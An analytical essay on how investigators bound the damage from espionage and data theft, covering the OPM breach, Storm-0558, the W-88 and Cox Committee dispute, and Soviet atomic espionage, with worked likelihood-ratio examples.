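Officials denied that the OPM breach had affected Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' own database of people with clearances. The Congressional Research Service noted that OPM had begun sending information on active clearances to Scattered Castles in the 2014 financial year, but could not tell whether OPM received any information from it. If it did, OPM's inventory would have had to include some intelligence officers.

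An upper bound on copying also does not show whether intruders changed the records. A source in the intelligence community asked Krebs on Security whether the intruders could have granted clearances to people they had already recruited, and the site had heard no good answer by September 2016. The Congressional Research Service reported no evidence of tampering, but also that some people thought the intruders could have altered or invented files unnoticed as far back as 2012. To rule out tampering, OPM would have needed to compare its records with a copy made before the intruders arrived, but it did not know when they arrived.

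Some evidence disappeared during the investigation. CyTech, a security firm, demonstrated a forensic tool at OPM in April 2015 and left its equipment there. OPM returned the equipment on 20 August with all the data deleted, one day before the House Oversight Committee ordered it to preserve its records. The committee obtained a sample of the tool's images the following April, but only because US-CERT had supplied them to OPM. The committee was entitled to complain, although on these dates the deletion did not breach the order.

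### The Democrats' dissent

The committee's Democratic members refused to support the report. Their senior member, Elijah Cummings, published a separate staff memo the same day, summarised in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016). He argued that the Republicans had played down the role of contractors and had unfairly blamed Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer. According to Cummings, OPM found the breach with tools Seymour had installed, and claims that a company had discovered it during a product demonstration were inaccurate.

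These objections are mostly about blame, but two of them bear on how to bound the loss. The Democrats said that the same adversary had targeted both OPM and its contractors, and that sensitive information about federal employees had been stolen from both. An assessment limited to OPM's own network would therefore have been too narrow. Cummings also stressed that nobody "from the Intelligence Community or anywhere else" had detected the attackers before OPM's new tools did. He said this to defend OPM, but it also means that the intelligence agencies' silence from 2012 to 2014 gives no assurance about what happened in those years.

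### The officers in Beijing

The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution, without waiting for a better estimate, according to a September 2015 Washington Post story that HeraldNet reprinted as *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*. The story relied on unnamed current and former officials, and the CIA declined to comment.

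The CIA's officers abroad were in danger because OPM did not have their records. They often pose as diplomats. The State Department's real employees went through OPM's background checks, but the CIA did its own. If China had OPM's files, it could compare them with an embassy's staff list, and anyone missing from the files might be a CIA officer. Even a complete inventory of the stolen data would not have included the people the CIA was most worried about.

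How well this kind of elimination works depends heavily on what share of the files the thief has. If an embassy had 1,000 American staff, of whom 50 were CIA officers, a thief with every real diplomat's file would find exactly 50 names missing, all of them CIA officers. If he had only 80 per cent of the files, 190 real diplomats would be missing as well, and only about one missing name in five would be a CIA officer. That is still better than the one in twenty among the whole staff, but he would have to investigate 240 people instead of 50.

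The CIA's decision depended on the extent of the theft, which Clapper said the agencies did not know in detail. They did know that the intruders had reached the relevant database and copied a large amount of data from it. With its officers' freedom at stake, the agency sensibly acted as if China had all the files. The withdrawal shows only that the CIA thought the risk too high, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that China had identified officers.

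Clapper told the senators that the breach was "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years." By April 2017 some officials took a milder view. Charles Phalen, who ran the bureau that had taken over OPM's background checks, said the breach was "less of a big deal holistically in terms of danger to people" than for the government's reputation. Mary Rose McCaffrey, a former CIA director of security, agreed, according to Nextgov's *Greatest Damage from OPM Breach was to Government's Reputation* (2017).

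Phalen had a reason to be reassuring, because his bureau needed applicants to trust it with the same kind of information. McCaffrey had less reason to be, so her opinion counts for more. Nextgov also reported that there was no firm evidence of criminals using the stolen data for identity theft. We can infer little about espionage from that, because a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to open credit accounts in the victims' names. Two years is also a short time to judge a theft that might help another country recognise or recruit officials for decades.

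### A stolen archive and a stolen key

An upper bound gives an agency little information when the intruder could reach almost everything, as the CIA's loss of its own hacking tools shows. The CIA's task force estimated that 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes were stolen, which it converted to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages of text. It said it was making "educated assumptions" about both the scope and the timing of the loss. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a censored excerpt of the task force's report from the Justice Department after it had been used as evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

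The network kept old data available to users indefinitely, so the thief could have reached years of past work as well as current files. Because little had been deleted, an inventory is easier to compile but very large. The task force tried to narrow its estimate of the loss by looking at where the published files came from. It assessed that WikiLeaks held everything in the collaboration site and the source-code store that those files came from. It thought WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, but excluding that folder would lower the 34-terabyte upper bound by only several terabytes, leaving it far above the lower bound.

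The number of pages taken is a poor guide to the harm. A few pages that let a foreign service recognise a tool could end an operation, while a terabyte of old test files might be worth nothing. The CIA could have limited the harm by planning how to replace or withdraw each tool if it became public, as the US did with its encryption keys, but the unit that built the tools had neglected to do so. Inventories and exposure windows help only if the victim has a reason to investigate. The task force warned that the theft might have stayed hidden if nobody had published the files, and that the same was true of "the vast majority of data" on comparable CIA systems.

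In 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of senior American officials. When a user logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a small file that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had stolen one of Microsoft's signing keys and could make its own tokens. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let those tokens work on company and government accounts too.

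In March 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major computer intrusions, reported that the key and the flaw together gave the group access to "essentially any Exchange Online account" (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024, quoted in Help Net Security, *A "cascade" of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes*, 2024). Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organisations, so an inventory of what the group could have reached would cover nearly all of the service's customers.

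Investigators identified far fewer victims, 22 organisations and more than 500 people. These included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The group probably read much less than it could have, because a spy service has limited time and particular interests. But the 500 are only the victims investigators know about, and how close that is to the true number depends on how well Microsoft and its customers could detect a forged token.

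The exposure window is equally hard to determine. Microsoft still did not know how the group had stolen the key, or when the group discovered that it would work on organisations' accounts. The key dated from 2016, so a cautious assessor would start the window for consumer accounts in that year, and for organisations' accounts when the flaw that let the key work on them first appeared. This upper bound is defensible, but it covers so many customers over such a long period that Microsoft can't use it to tell any of them whether somebody read their email.

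## Inferring theft from a rival's later weapons and products

OPM learned of its loss when someone found an intruder, and the NSA when a leaker came forward. In other cases, the first sign of a theft is a rival's weapon or product. A foreign state may test a warhead that seems too advanced given its earlier work, or a competitor's machine may behave oddly like the victim's own. The victim then has to infer the theft from it.

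### When a resemblance is evidence

A resemblance is evidence of theft only to the extent that theft makes it more probable than the innocent explanations do. A rival may design the same thing independently, read about it in open sources, or learn it through legitimate contact such as conferences and joint projects. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the resemblance if theft occurred, divided by its probability if theft did not occur. An assessor multiplies the earlier odds of theft by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, even a striking resemblance leaves the odds unchanged.

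Suppose that an engine maker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a competitor stole its plans, which is odds of 1 to 4. The competitor then sells an engine with the same unusual cooling system. If it had the plans, the firm thinks, there is a 90 per cent chance that it would have used the system. Without the plans, the firm gives a 50 per cent chance that the competitor relied on its own engineers, 30 per cent that it worked from published papers, and 20 per cent that it learned from a supplier they share. Its own engineers would have hit on the system 40 per cent of the time, and the papers or the supplier would have led to it 80 per cent of the time. The probability of the cooling system without theft is therefore:

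0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.6

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. This raises the odds of theft from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the probability from 20 to 27 per cent. If the firm had forgotten about the papers and the supplier, it would have divided by 0.4 and arrived at 36 per cent.

Suppose that the competitor's engine also has a useless bolt hole where the firm's own design has one left over from an abandoned version. Someone copying the plans might reproduce the hole half the time. An independent engineer would put a useless hole there perhaps once in a thousand designs. The likelihood ratio is 500, so this detail alone would raise the original odds to 125 to 1, a probability of more than 99 per cent.

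The cooling system is weak evidence of theft because good engineers tend to find a working design like this one on their own, while the hole is strong evidence because nobody had a reason to put it there. An assessor can multiply the ratios for several features only if the features are independent. If a small engine needs both a certain cooling system and a certain fuel pump, finding the pump as well as the cooling system adds little evidence.

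Even a very high ratio shows only that the rival had the information and used it. It does not measure the head start, which is the time the theft saved. To estimate the head start, the assessor needs to know how far the rival would have got alone, which he also needs for the ratio's denominator. In the most famous American case of this kind, people disagreed mainly about how far the rival would have got without the theft.

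### The W-88 warhead

The United States carries the W-88 nuclear warhead on its Trident submarines. It has a yield of about 500 kilotons, some 30 times that of the bombs dropped on Japan, yet it fits in a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches across at the base, according to a description for the Arms Control Association by Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked closely with the US weapons program. A state that wants to put nuclear missiles on trucks or submarines needs warheads that are small for their power.

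China's warheads had been large. Between 1992 and 1996 it carried out underground tests, apparently to develop smaller and lighter ones, according to a congressional overview reprinted by the Arms Control Association. US officials began to argue about whether China had used stolen American designs to develop them, and the Department of Energy, which owns the US weapons laboratories, started an investigation.

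U.S. analysts could not take a Chinese warhead apart. They had estimates of how powerful China's nuclear explosions were, and they knew that China was developing mobile missiles. This evidence was closer to the kind of similarity that independent designers would produce than to an arbitrary detail that suggests copying. Any state building mobile missiles would try to make small warheads, whether or not it had stolen anything.

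In 1995 a "walk-in", a Chinese citizen who approached the CIA unasked, handed over a pile of documents outside China. One of them, dated 1988 and classified as secret by China, contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other US warheads, according to *China* (Kan, 2000), a survey for the Congressional Research Service.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, but nobody has explained why. Kan lists several theories. China may have wanted to make its arsenal look more formidable, set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or throw suspicion on Chinese students there so that they would come home. It may also have made a mistake. Alternatively, a rival of China could have planted the papers, or the walk-in could have sold them for money.

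A planted document can still be good evidence of a leak. If the document was Chinese and contained classified American information, somebody in China had obtained that information. But the sender chose what to include, so an assessor can learn little from it about what else China had. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), a group at Stanford University, added in *The Cox Committee Report* that even a genuine document would not show where the leak had happened.

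The document also changed how analysts saw the tests, which they re-examined once they suspected that China had W-88 data. A House committee later wrote that the tests had raised suspicions and that the document had "definitely confirmed" them. The document did confirm that China had information about the W-88, but it could not show whether China had used that information in the warheads it tested.

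The Energy Department nevertheless looked for a thief at one laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico. It compared a list of people who had worked on the W-88 with a list of those who had travelled to China or met Chinese scientists, and by the spring of 1995 it had a suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. The document covered other warheads too, and many people outside Los Alamos had W-88 data, but for years the investigators concentrated on Lee. In April 1999 the FBI apparently decided that the inquiry had been too narrow and widened it. Prosecutors charged Lee that December with mishandling nuclear weapons information, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail, until he pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000. The judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

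### The Cox Committee

The House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, in June 1998 to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee turned to nuclear weapons only after Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, alerted it to the problem on 15 October, and it took testimony on the subject on 12 November and 16 December. It approved its secret report unanimously on 30 December and published a censored version in May 1999.

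The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, and that this had saved China years of work. It rejected the objection that China could have developed such weapons alone, arguing that China's 45 nuclear tests in more than 30 years were too few, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France.

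This argument concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that China would have tested such warheads without theft. If China could hardly have built small modern warheads without help, its tests in the 1990s are strong evidence of theft. But comparing the two countries' test totals is a poor way to show that it needed help. The American total covers dozens of weapons over half a century, many of them built before anyone knew that a small thermonuclear warhead was possible. A country that starts later knows it can be done and can skip many of the mistakes. A country's total also doesn't show how many tests it needed for a single design.

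John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, used the same fact to argue the opposite. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he pointed out that China had carried out fewer than 50 tests and built a fraction as many weapons as the United States, and concluded that its designs could not be equal to America's even if it had stolen information. Few tests may mean that China needed help, or that it could not have done much with the help it got, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

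### Walpole's five categories

The committee had recommended a full damage assessment. In February 1999 George Tenet, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies, assigned it to Robert Walpole, the national intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programs. Walpole's team included analysts from the CIA, the Defense Department, the FBI and several other agencies, and weapon designers from the laboratories. Tenet described the team's work in the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999).

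The team studied China's whole nuclear weapons program and asked where American information had played a part. This is a better starting point than a list of stolen secrets, because an assessor cannot judge what a theft contributed without knowing what else the thief had to work with.

Walpole told his team to sort their material into "what we know, what we don't know, what we can't know," what they judged from evidence, and what they speculated from experience. The CIA's published findings do not carry these labels, but some are fairly easy to categorize.

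- **Known:** China obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage.
- **Not known:** whether it passed any of that information to other countries.
- **Unknowable:** how much each source contributed to China's progress.
- **Judged:** espionage "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons.
- **Speculated:** with more modern American technology in hand, China might be less worried about sharing its older technology.

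The finding about sources is the most important for anyone inferring theft from a product. The assessors wrote that China had advanced through espionage, contact with American and other scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the press, declassified American documents, and its own work, and that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

The CIA might one day have recruited a source who could tell it whether China had shared American secrets with another country. But even a perfect source in a Chinese laboratory might have been unable to say how much those secrets contributed to a design. Suppose that a designer calculated a shape himself, saw something like it in a conference paper, and then read a stolen document that confirmed it. If any two of the three would have been enough for him to go ahead, removing one would not have changed his decision, and it makes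 no sense to ask what percentage came from espionage. Records can still help establish the order of events, as they did for historians of Soviet atomic espionage after the Cold War.

A panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. Some people had wanted an outside review in case critics accused the intelligence agencies of protecting President Clinton's policy of engagement with China. That suspicion had a basis, because the press had reported that a White House official asked the CIA in 1997 for an alternative assessment that played down the Energy Department's conclusions. Jeremiah's panel also criticised the intelligence agencies for having "too little depth", so its support for Walpole's team looks less like a favour.

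### The two reports side by side

The committee settled its conclusions in December, before Walpole's assessment began, but released its public report five weeks after the assessment's key findings. Readers could easily mistake the report for the later and better-informed work. Kan and the Congressional Research Service quote the main claims, and the Los Angeles Times article *China Spying Systematic, Extensive, Panel Concludes* compares the two.

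| Claim | Cox Committee | Walpole's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Seven warheads, including "every currently deployed thermonuclear warhead in the U.S. ballistic missile arsenal" | "Several" modern reentry vehicles, including the one that carries the W-88, and features of the neutron bomb |
| What kind of information | Design information "on a par with our own" | "Basic design information" and design concepts; unknown whether China had any blueprints |
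| Effect on China's program | Helped China "fabricate and successfully test" its next generation of weapons | "Probably accelerated" the development of future weapons |
| How China would use it | It "will exploit elements" of the American designs | "More likely" to inform its own program than to copy American weapons |
| Results so far | China "leaped, in a handful of years" from 1950s capabilities to modern designs | No "apparent modernization" of the missiles and warheads in service |
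| Share due to espionage | Hard to assess "because so much is unknown", but China could not have done it alone | "Cannot be determined" |

The two agree more than the politics of the time suggested. Both found that China had stolen classified weapons information and was still trying to get more, and neither thought the theft had changed the nuclear balance. The United States had about 6,000 warheads, while China had two dozen long-range missiles.

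The two findings do not quite contradict each other, because the committee was describing designs that China had tested, while Walpole's team was describing weapons that China had deployed. A country can have a modern design for years before it builds a missile to carry the weapon, so the lack of new Chinese weapons in 1999 was weak evidence that the theft had done little harm.

The main conflict is over what China had. Spratt gave the intelligence agencies' best estimate, which was that China had design information on two warheads, the W-88 and the older W-70, a neutron bomb. For four more it had classified information, such as the ratio of weight to explosive power, but no design information. The committee's phrase "stolen design information" on the most advanced American weapons is therefore accurate for one modern warhead, but a reader would take it to cover all of them.

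The phrase "on a par with our own" is worse, because it blurs the difference between having information about a weapon and being able to build it, which is much harder. The W-88 has several thousand parts, and Spratt wrote that most people who knew the subject found it hard to believe that China had all the plans. Walpole's team didn't know whether China had any of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* quoted a senior intelligence official as saying, "We can't determine how much they got."

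### The critics and the committee's reply

Spratt voted for the report and criticised it on the day it came out. He agreed with the committee that security at the laboratories was poor. But he said it had relied on a few witnesses who lacked the technical background to judge what China had gained, and had not had time to hear from veterans of the laboratories such as Harold Agnew and John Foster. Agnew, who ran Los Alamos when it developed the W-88, wrote to the Wall Street Journal that the computer printouts would give China a general idea of the warhead, but that manufacturing it would be "a different matter". Foster was on Jeremiah's panel, so the intelligence agencies did get the kind of expert review that the committee had missed.

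Spratt's article appeared in *The Cox Report*, a special section of *Arms Control Today*. The other contributors included Garwin and Jonathan Pollack, an Asia specialist at the RAND Corporation, who wrote "The Cox Report's 'Dirty Little Secret'". Garwin argued that China would gain little from building American warheads, because it would require an enormous investment and did not suit China's strategy. He was addressing the harm from any theft, which leaves open whether China stole anything.

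In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky asked what China had gained beyond what was already public, whether it was enough for new weapons without more tests, and what such weapons would do to American security. He found no answers in the committee's report, and no evidence that the loss of W-88 information had influenced any Chinese weapon. Johnston and colleagues, including Panofsky, also found nothing in the report that traced China's weapons to American sources.

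Nobody has yet publicly traced a Chinese warhead to an American design, so that objection still stands. The argument about testing has held up less well. Panofsky doubted that China could deploy new weapons without breaking the nuclear test ban treaty it signed in 1996. But by then China had already tested its small warheads, and it could build missiles for them later without another nuclear test.

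Nicholas Rostow, who had been the Cox Committee's deputy staff director, answered the Stanford group with a list of 50 factual errors in its essays. According to Kan's summary of the reply, Rostow called the committee's report "factually accurate" and said that almost all its important findings were based on classified information. The Stanford group had admitted that secret evidence might support some of the claims it attacked, so he had a point. But Spratt had seen the committee's secret evidence and still objected. Walpole's team had at least as much access and wrote a more cautious report.

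A presidential advisory board under Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, also had access to secret material. It reviewed more than 700 documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. The board endorsed Walpole's assessment as the most accurate, and rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that China had nearly duplicated the W-88. It found that in most of the cases at the laboratories, the record supported "plausible inferences — but not irrefutable proof" about the source and scope of the espionage.

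### What Chinese accounts add

The Chinese government denied all the allegations. In July 1999 it announced that it had mastered the neutron bomb and the technology for small warheads, and said it was "logical and natural" for a country with the hydrogen bomb to do so by its own efforts. Hu Side, who had run China's nuclear weapons laboratory, said the main secret the United States gave away was that such weapons worked. He also said the shape of China's new warheads was the only logical one for fitting them into narrow missile cones.

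Hu had an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim, if true, would weaken the inference of theft. If physics allows few workable designs, two teams will independently arrive at similar ones, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

The fullest history is *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) by Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist who trained in Beijing. Zhang used Chinese-language sources that earlier researchers had not analysed to work out the purpose of each Chinese test. According to the encyclopedia article *Cox Report*, he found that Chinese scientists had mastered an important technique for small warheads, adding gas to the fission stage, years before China was supposed to have stolen the data. The American physicist Edward Teller had proposed the idea in 1947. Zhang concluded that the dates of China's warheads go "a long way toward a refutation"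 of the committee's report.

The dates rule out theft as the origin of anything China had mastered before the theft, but they are less helpful for the neutron bomb. Zhang found that the physicist Yu Min had settled on an approach by 1978, using information from news reports. American officials date the loss of the W-70 design only to the late 1970s, so it is unclear whether Yu settled on his approach before the theft. Ray (2015) found that China was interested in the weapon by 1977 and tested one in September 1988, but found no evidence that China deployed it. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, a review of Zhang's book among others, explains that Deng Xiaoping and like-minded officials decided against deployment because such a weapon did not fit China's focus on deterrence, so the decision is not evidence of where the design came from.

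Zhang also reports that Los Alamos scientists later re-examined the walk-in's documents and concluded that they were specifications for makers of re-entry vehicles rather than for weapon designers, and that the supposed secrets were fairly basic. This fits the direction of the FBI's inquiry, which by October 2000 had moved toward the Pentagon and its contractors. Intelligence agencies had by then concluded that China's spies had taken more missile secrets than nuclear ones. If that is right, Wen Ho Lee's investigators had started with the wrong suspect and possibly the wrong kind of organisation.

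Chinese sources may overstate the originality of the country's weapon scientists because, as Zhao notes, the state has held them up as models of patriotism since the late 1990s. But he thinks the Chinese government may dislike how much technical detail Zhang's book reveals, so the book is unlikely to be an official defence.

People who accept Zhang's technical history can still believe in the theft. A writer for the National Institute for Public Policy relies on him for the details of two warheads, one for the DF-31 missile and a lighter, 95-kilogram one for the DF-41, but describes Chinese nuclear espionage as apparently "quite successful". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*, Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos intelligence official who repeatedly visited China's weapons program, thought the Chinese had collected papers, data and people from the open scientific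 world and built their technology "one graduate student at a time", but had also used espionage.

Zhang's conclusion is close to Walpole's. He writes that from public information "we cannot determine which ideas, if any" China took from its intelligence on American programs, but that Chinese experts must have done most of the calculations and engineering themselves. The contribution of espionage is still unknown after 26 years and a great deal of new evidence about the Chinese side.

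### Products that settled the question

In other cases, a rival's product has been clear evidence of copying. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not then at war with Japan, kept them. Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29, and his engineers took one of the three apart. In August 1947 three bombers that looked like B-29s flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers could have taken them for the captured aircraft, but a fourth plane followed, a passenger version that the Americans had never built. The Soviet Union was clearly making its own version of the bomber, which it called the Tu-4.

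The Americans already knew that the Soviet Union had the B-29s, so they only had to find out whether it had used them. Another country could have built a heavy bomber on its own, but it would not have arrived at the same outline and proportions throughout. The Tu-4 was not an exact copy, since it had Soviet engines and guns, and observers at the air show could not tell how many years Tupolev had saved.

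The second case involves software from American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company that supplied wind turbine control systems to its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel. In 2011 Sinovel abruptly stopped accepting deliveries. That June, American Superconductor's engineers found a Sinovel turbine in China running an unreleased version of their software.

The unreleased version of the code pointed to theft because no legitimate delivery could have included it. Sinovel had bought a great deal from American Superconductor, so finding released code in a turbine would have had an innocent explanation. American Superconductor traced the leak to an employee of its Austrian subsidiary, who confessed, and in January 2018 an American jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets.

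Software is a good place to look for copying because it contains many details that serve no purpose, such as the names programmers choose, old comments and uncorrected mistakes. A thief who copies the files copies these too, often without noticing. Seismic recordings of an underground explosion contain no comparable details. Owners can also add such details deliberately, as mapmakers have done with streets that do not exist, and AI developers can test a rival's model for similar marks.

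## Cold War estimates checked against Soviet records

The American specialists who tried to work out what China had gained from stolen warhead secrets could not check their answer against Chinese records. But historians can now compare a few old damage estimates with what the Soviets knew and did. Around the end of the Cold War, Soviet weapon designers began to speak publicly, retired intelligence officers published their own accounts, and Russian archives released some of the papers that spies had sent to Moscow.

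### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five months later Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, confessed that he had passed the Soviets secrets from the wartime American project. He had worked on uranium processing in New York and then, from August 1944 to June 1946, on the bomb at Los Alamos. American officials wanted to know how much time he and other spies had saved the Soviet Union.

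Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in a November 1950 interview that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by between one and two years, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). The figure usually cited, 18 months, comes from *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the American program. The staff wrote that four people had together advanced the Soviet program "by 18 months as a minimum", but writers who repeat the number often leave out "as a minimum".

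During the war the United States had built three plants, each using a different process to extract uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs. One process proved far superior, and Fuchs had worked on it, so the staff thought the Soviet Union could avoid many of the costly false leads. They also wrote that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned through espionage by the end of 1945.

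This method measures what the secret was worth to the United States rather than to the Soviet Union, though it is reasonable when nobody can see into the thief's laboratories. The United States had plenty of uranium, money and machinery and mostly lacked knowledge, while the Soviet Union had good physicists but almost no uranium in 1945. The Soviet Union also followed the false leads that the staff expected it to skip. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet Union, like the United States, "pursued every path".

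One of the four was Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist who had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950. The staff had no proof that he had ever spied, but they reasoned that the Soviet Union now knew everything he knew, so the consequences were the same either way. That reasoning holds for Soviet knowledge in 1951 but not for the head start, because a man who changed sides in 1950 can't have hastened a bomb tested in 1949 unless he was already passing secrets.

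The British government was more reluctant to give an answer. In June 1951 a member of Parliament pressed the prime minister, Clement Attlee, for a public account. According to Hansard (1951), the record of parliamentary debates, he replied that it would be very difficult to state "what we imagined—because we cannot know" the Soviet Union knew.

### Evidence from the Soviet program

The first Soviet bomb followed the design of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, confirmed this after decades of official denial. He told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design but built the American one first because they knew it would work. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, calls the Soviet bomb an exact copy. Holloway thinks it probably was not, because a perfect copy costs more to make than a close one.

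Espionage had shaped the project well before that. In March 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, wrote to his superiors that intelligence on British and American work was of enormous value and would let Soviet scientists bypass many laborious stages. By the middle of the year he was praising a further 237 documents. But he couldn't tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. According to a Carnegie Corporation account (1995) of Holloway's book, he proposed lines of research in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues worked out the answers for themselves.

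Later estimates of the time saved are close to the American ones. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, put it at "approximately a year". They work at the institute that Kurchatov founded and have some reason to prefer a low number. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union six months to two years. Holloway's book implies a larger saving, between 16 months and a little over three years, because it suggests that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence.

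In September 1951, about two years after first testing a copy of the American bomb, Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. Without the American plans, they might have finished this design sooner, because they would not have divided their effort, or later, because they learned a lot from building and testing the copy. Two years is therefore a plausible estimate of how much the plans sped up the first Soviet test, though the true figure could be lower or higher.

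The estimate of 18 months has held up well as a central figure, but the evidence doesn't support it as a minimum. The agreement among estimates is also a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because later writers knew the American figure when they made their own, and all of them had to imagine a Soviet project that never existed.

The staff made a good estimate despite errors in their list of spies. They included Pontecorvo without proof and missed Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos. Pruitt recounts that the public learned about Hall only in the 1990s, when the US government released Soviet messages that its codebreakers had deciphered. The staff also missed Oscar Seborer, a technician who is the subject of a recent Los Alamos paper, *Oscar Seborer*. The omissions had little effect on the estimate because Fuchs alone had passed on so much of the important information, and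 the others' material overlapped with his.

### Why uranium limited the saving

A bomb needs a working design and enough plutonium or uranium-235, and scientists can work on both at once. The project finishes when the slower part does. Suppose a country needs 60 months to design a bomb on its own and 48 months to make the plutonium. Stolen plans cut the design work to 24 months. The theft saves 36 months of design work, but the bomb comes only 12 months sooner because the country still has to wait for the plutonium. If making the plutonium had taken 60 months, the plans would not have sped up the project at all.

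The Soviet project spent much of its time waiting for uranium, and more secrets would hardly have shortened the wait. Kurchatov started in 1943 with 20 kilograms, and that July he asked that the country accumulate 100 tons over the next two years. By the spring of 1944 his laboratory had finished its theoretical research but needed more uranium to begin practical work. In September, after studying 3,000 pages of new material on the foreign work, Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, that the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". In the full letter, which Kovalchuk and colleagues reproduce, he called the supply of raw materials one of the worst problems.

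In August 1945 the Soviet Union still did not know where it would find enough uranium. It discovered large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany only in 1946. Before that, Khariton had gone to Germany with a search party and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. Kurchatov thought this find had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Some estimates credit all the spies together with saving a year, although the two savings may overlap and we can't simply add or compare them.

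Kurchatov's first target date for a bomb was 1947. Trouble in the plutonium plants, including a reactor he had to shut down for a year, pushed it back to August 1949, even though Soviet intelligence had supplied a detailed description of the bomb in 1945. The delay is good evidence that plutonium held up the project for much of that time. It also means secrets about making plutonium could be more valuable than drawings of the bomb. The Joint Committee's staff understood this, which is partly why they ranked Pontecorvo second after Fuchs.

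The value of the intelligence also depended on whether Soviet leaders believed it. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, as the German army approached the city, and nobody acted on it for almost a year. Beria suspected a trap. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, nearly four years after the report arrived.

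An American assessor also needed a baseline, the date by which the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without help. In 1946 the CIA forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 its analysts wrote that a bomb before 1953 was doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. Anyone who subtracted the date of the first Soviet test from 1953 would have credited the spies with saving about four years. The 1946 forecast was vaguer but more accurate, since it includes the dates that Holloway gives for a Soviet bomb without espionage.

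### What Fuchs gave away about the hydrogen bomb

Fuchs had also attended a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses a fission bomb to start nuclear fusion. He confessed in January 1950, shortly before President Truman announced that the United States would develop the weapon. Its supporters, led by the physicist Edward Teller, argued that Fuchs might have given the Soviet Union a head start.

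Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, disagreed. In May 1952 he wrote to Dean that American work in 1950 had shown "every important point" of the early program to be wrong, and that if the Russians had started from what Fuchs told them, "it must have led to the same failure." Bethe also wrote a secret history of the American hydrogen bomb, which the government later released in part. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the history describes how the program abandoned the first design, known as the classical Super, and reached a workable one through a series of "accidental" events.

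Teller replied that the discovery was no accident, and that the Soviet Union could have made it by modifying the early ideas. He also feared that Fuchs had passed on radiation implosion, which was discussed at the 1946 conference and became central to the workable design of 1951. Both men had something to defend, because the classical Super was largely Teller's idea and Bethe had doubted that the United States should hurry to build such a weapon.

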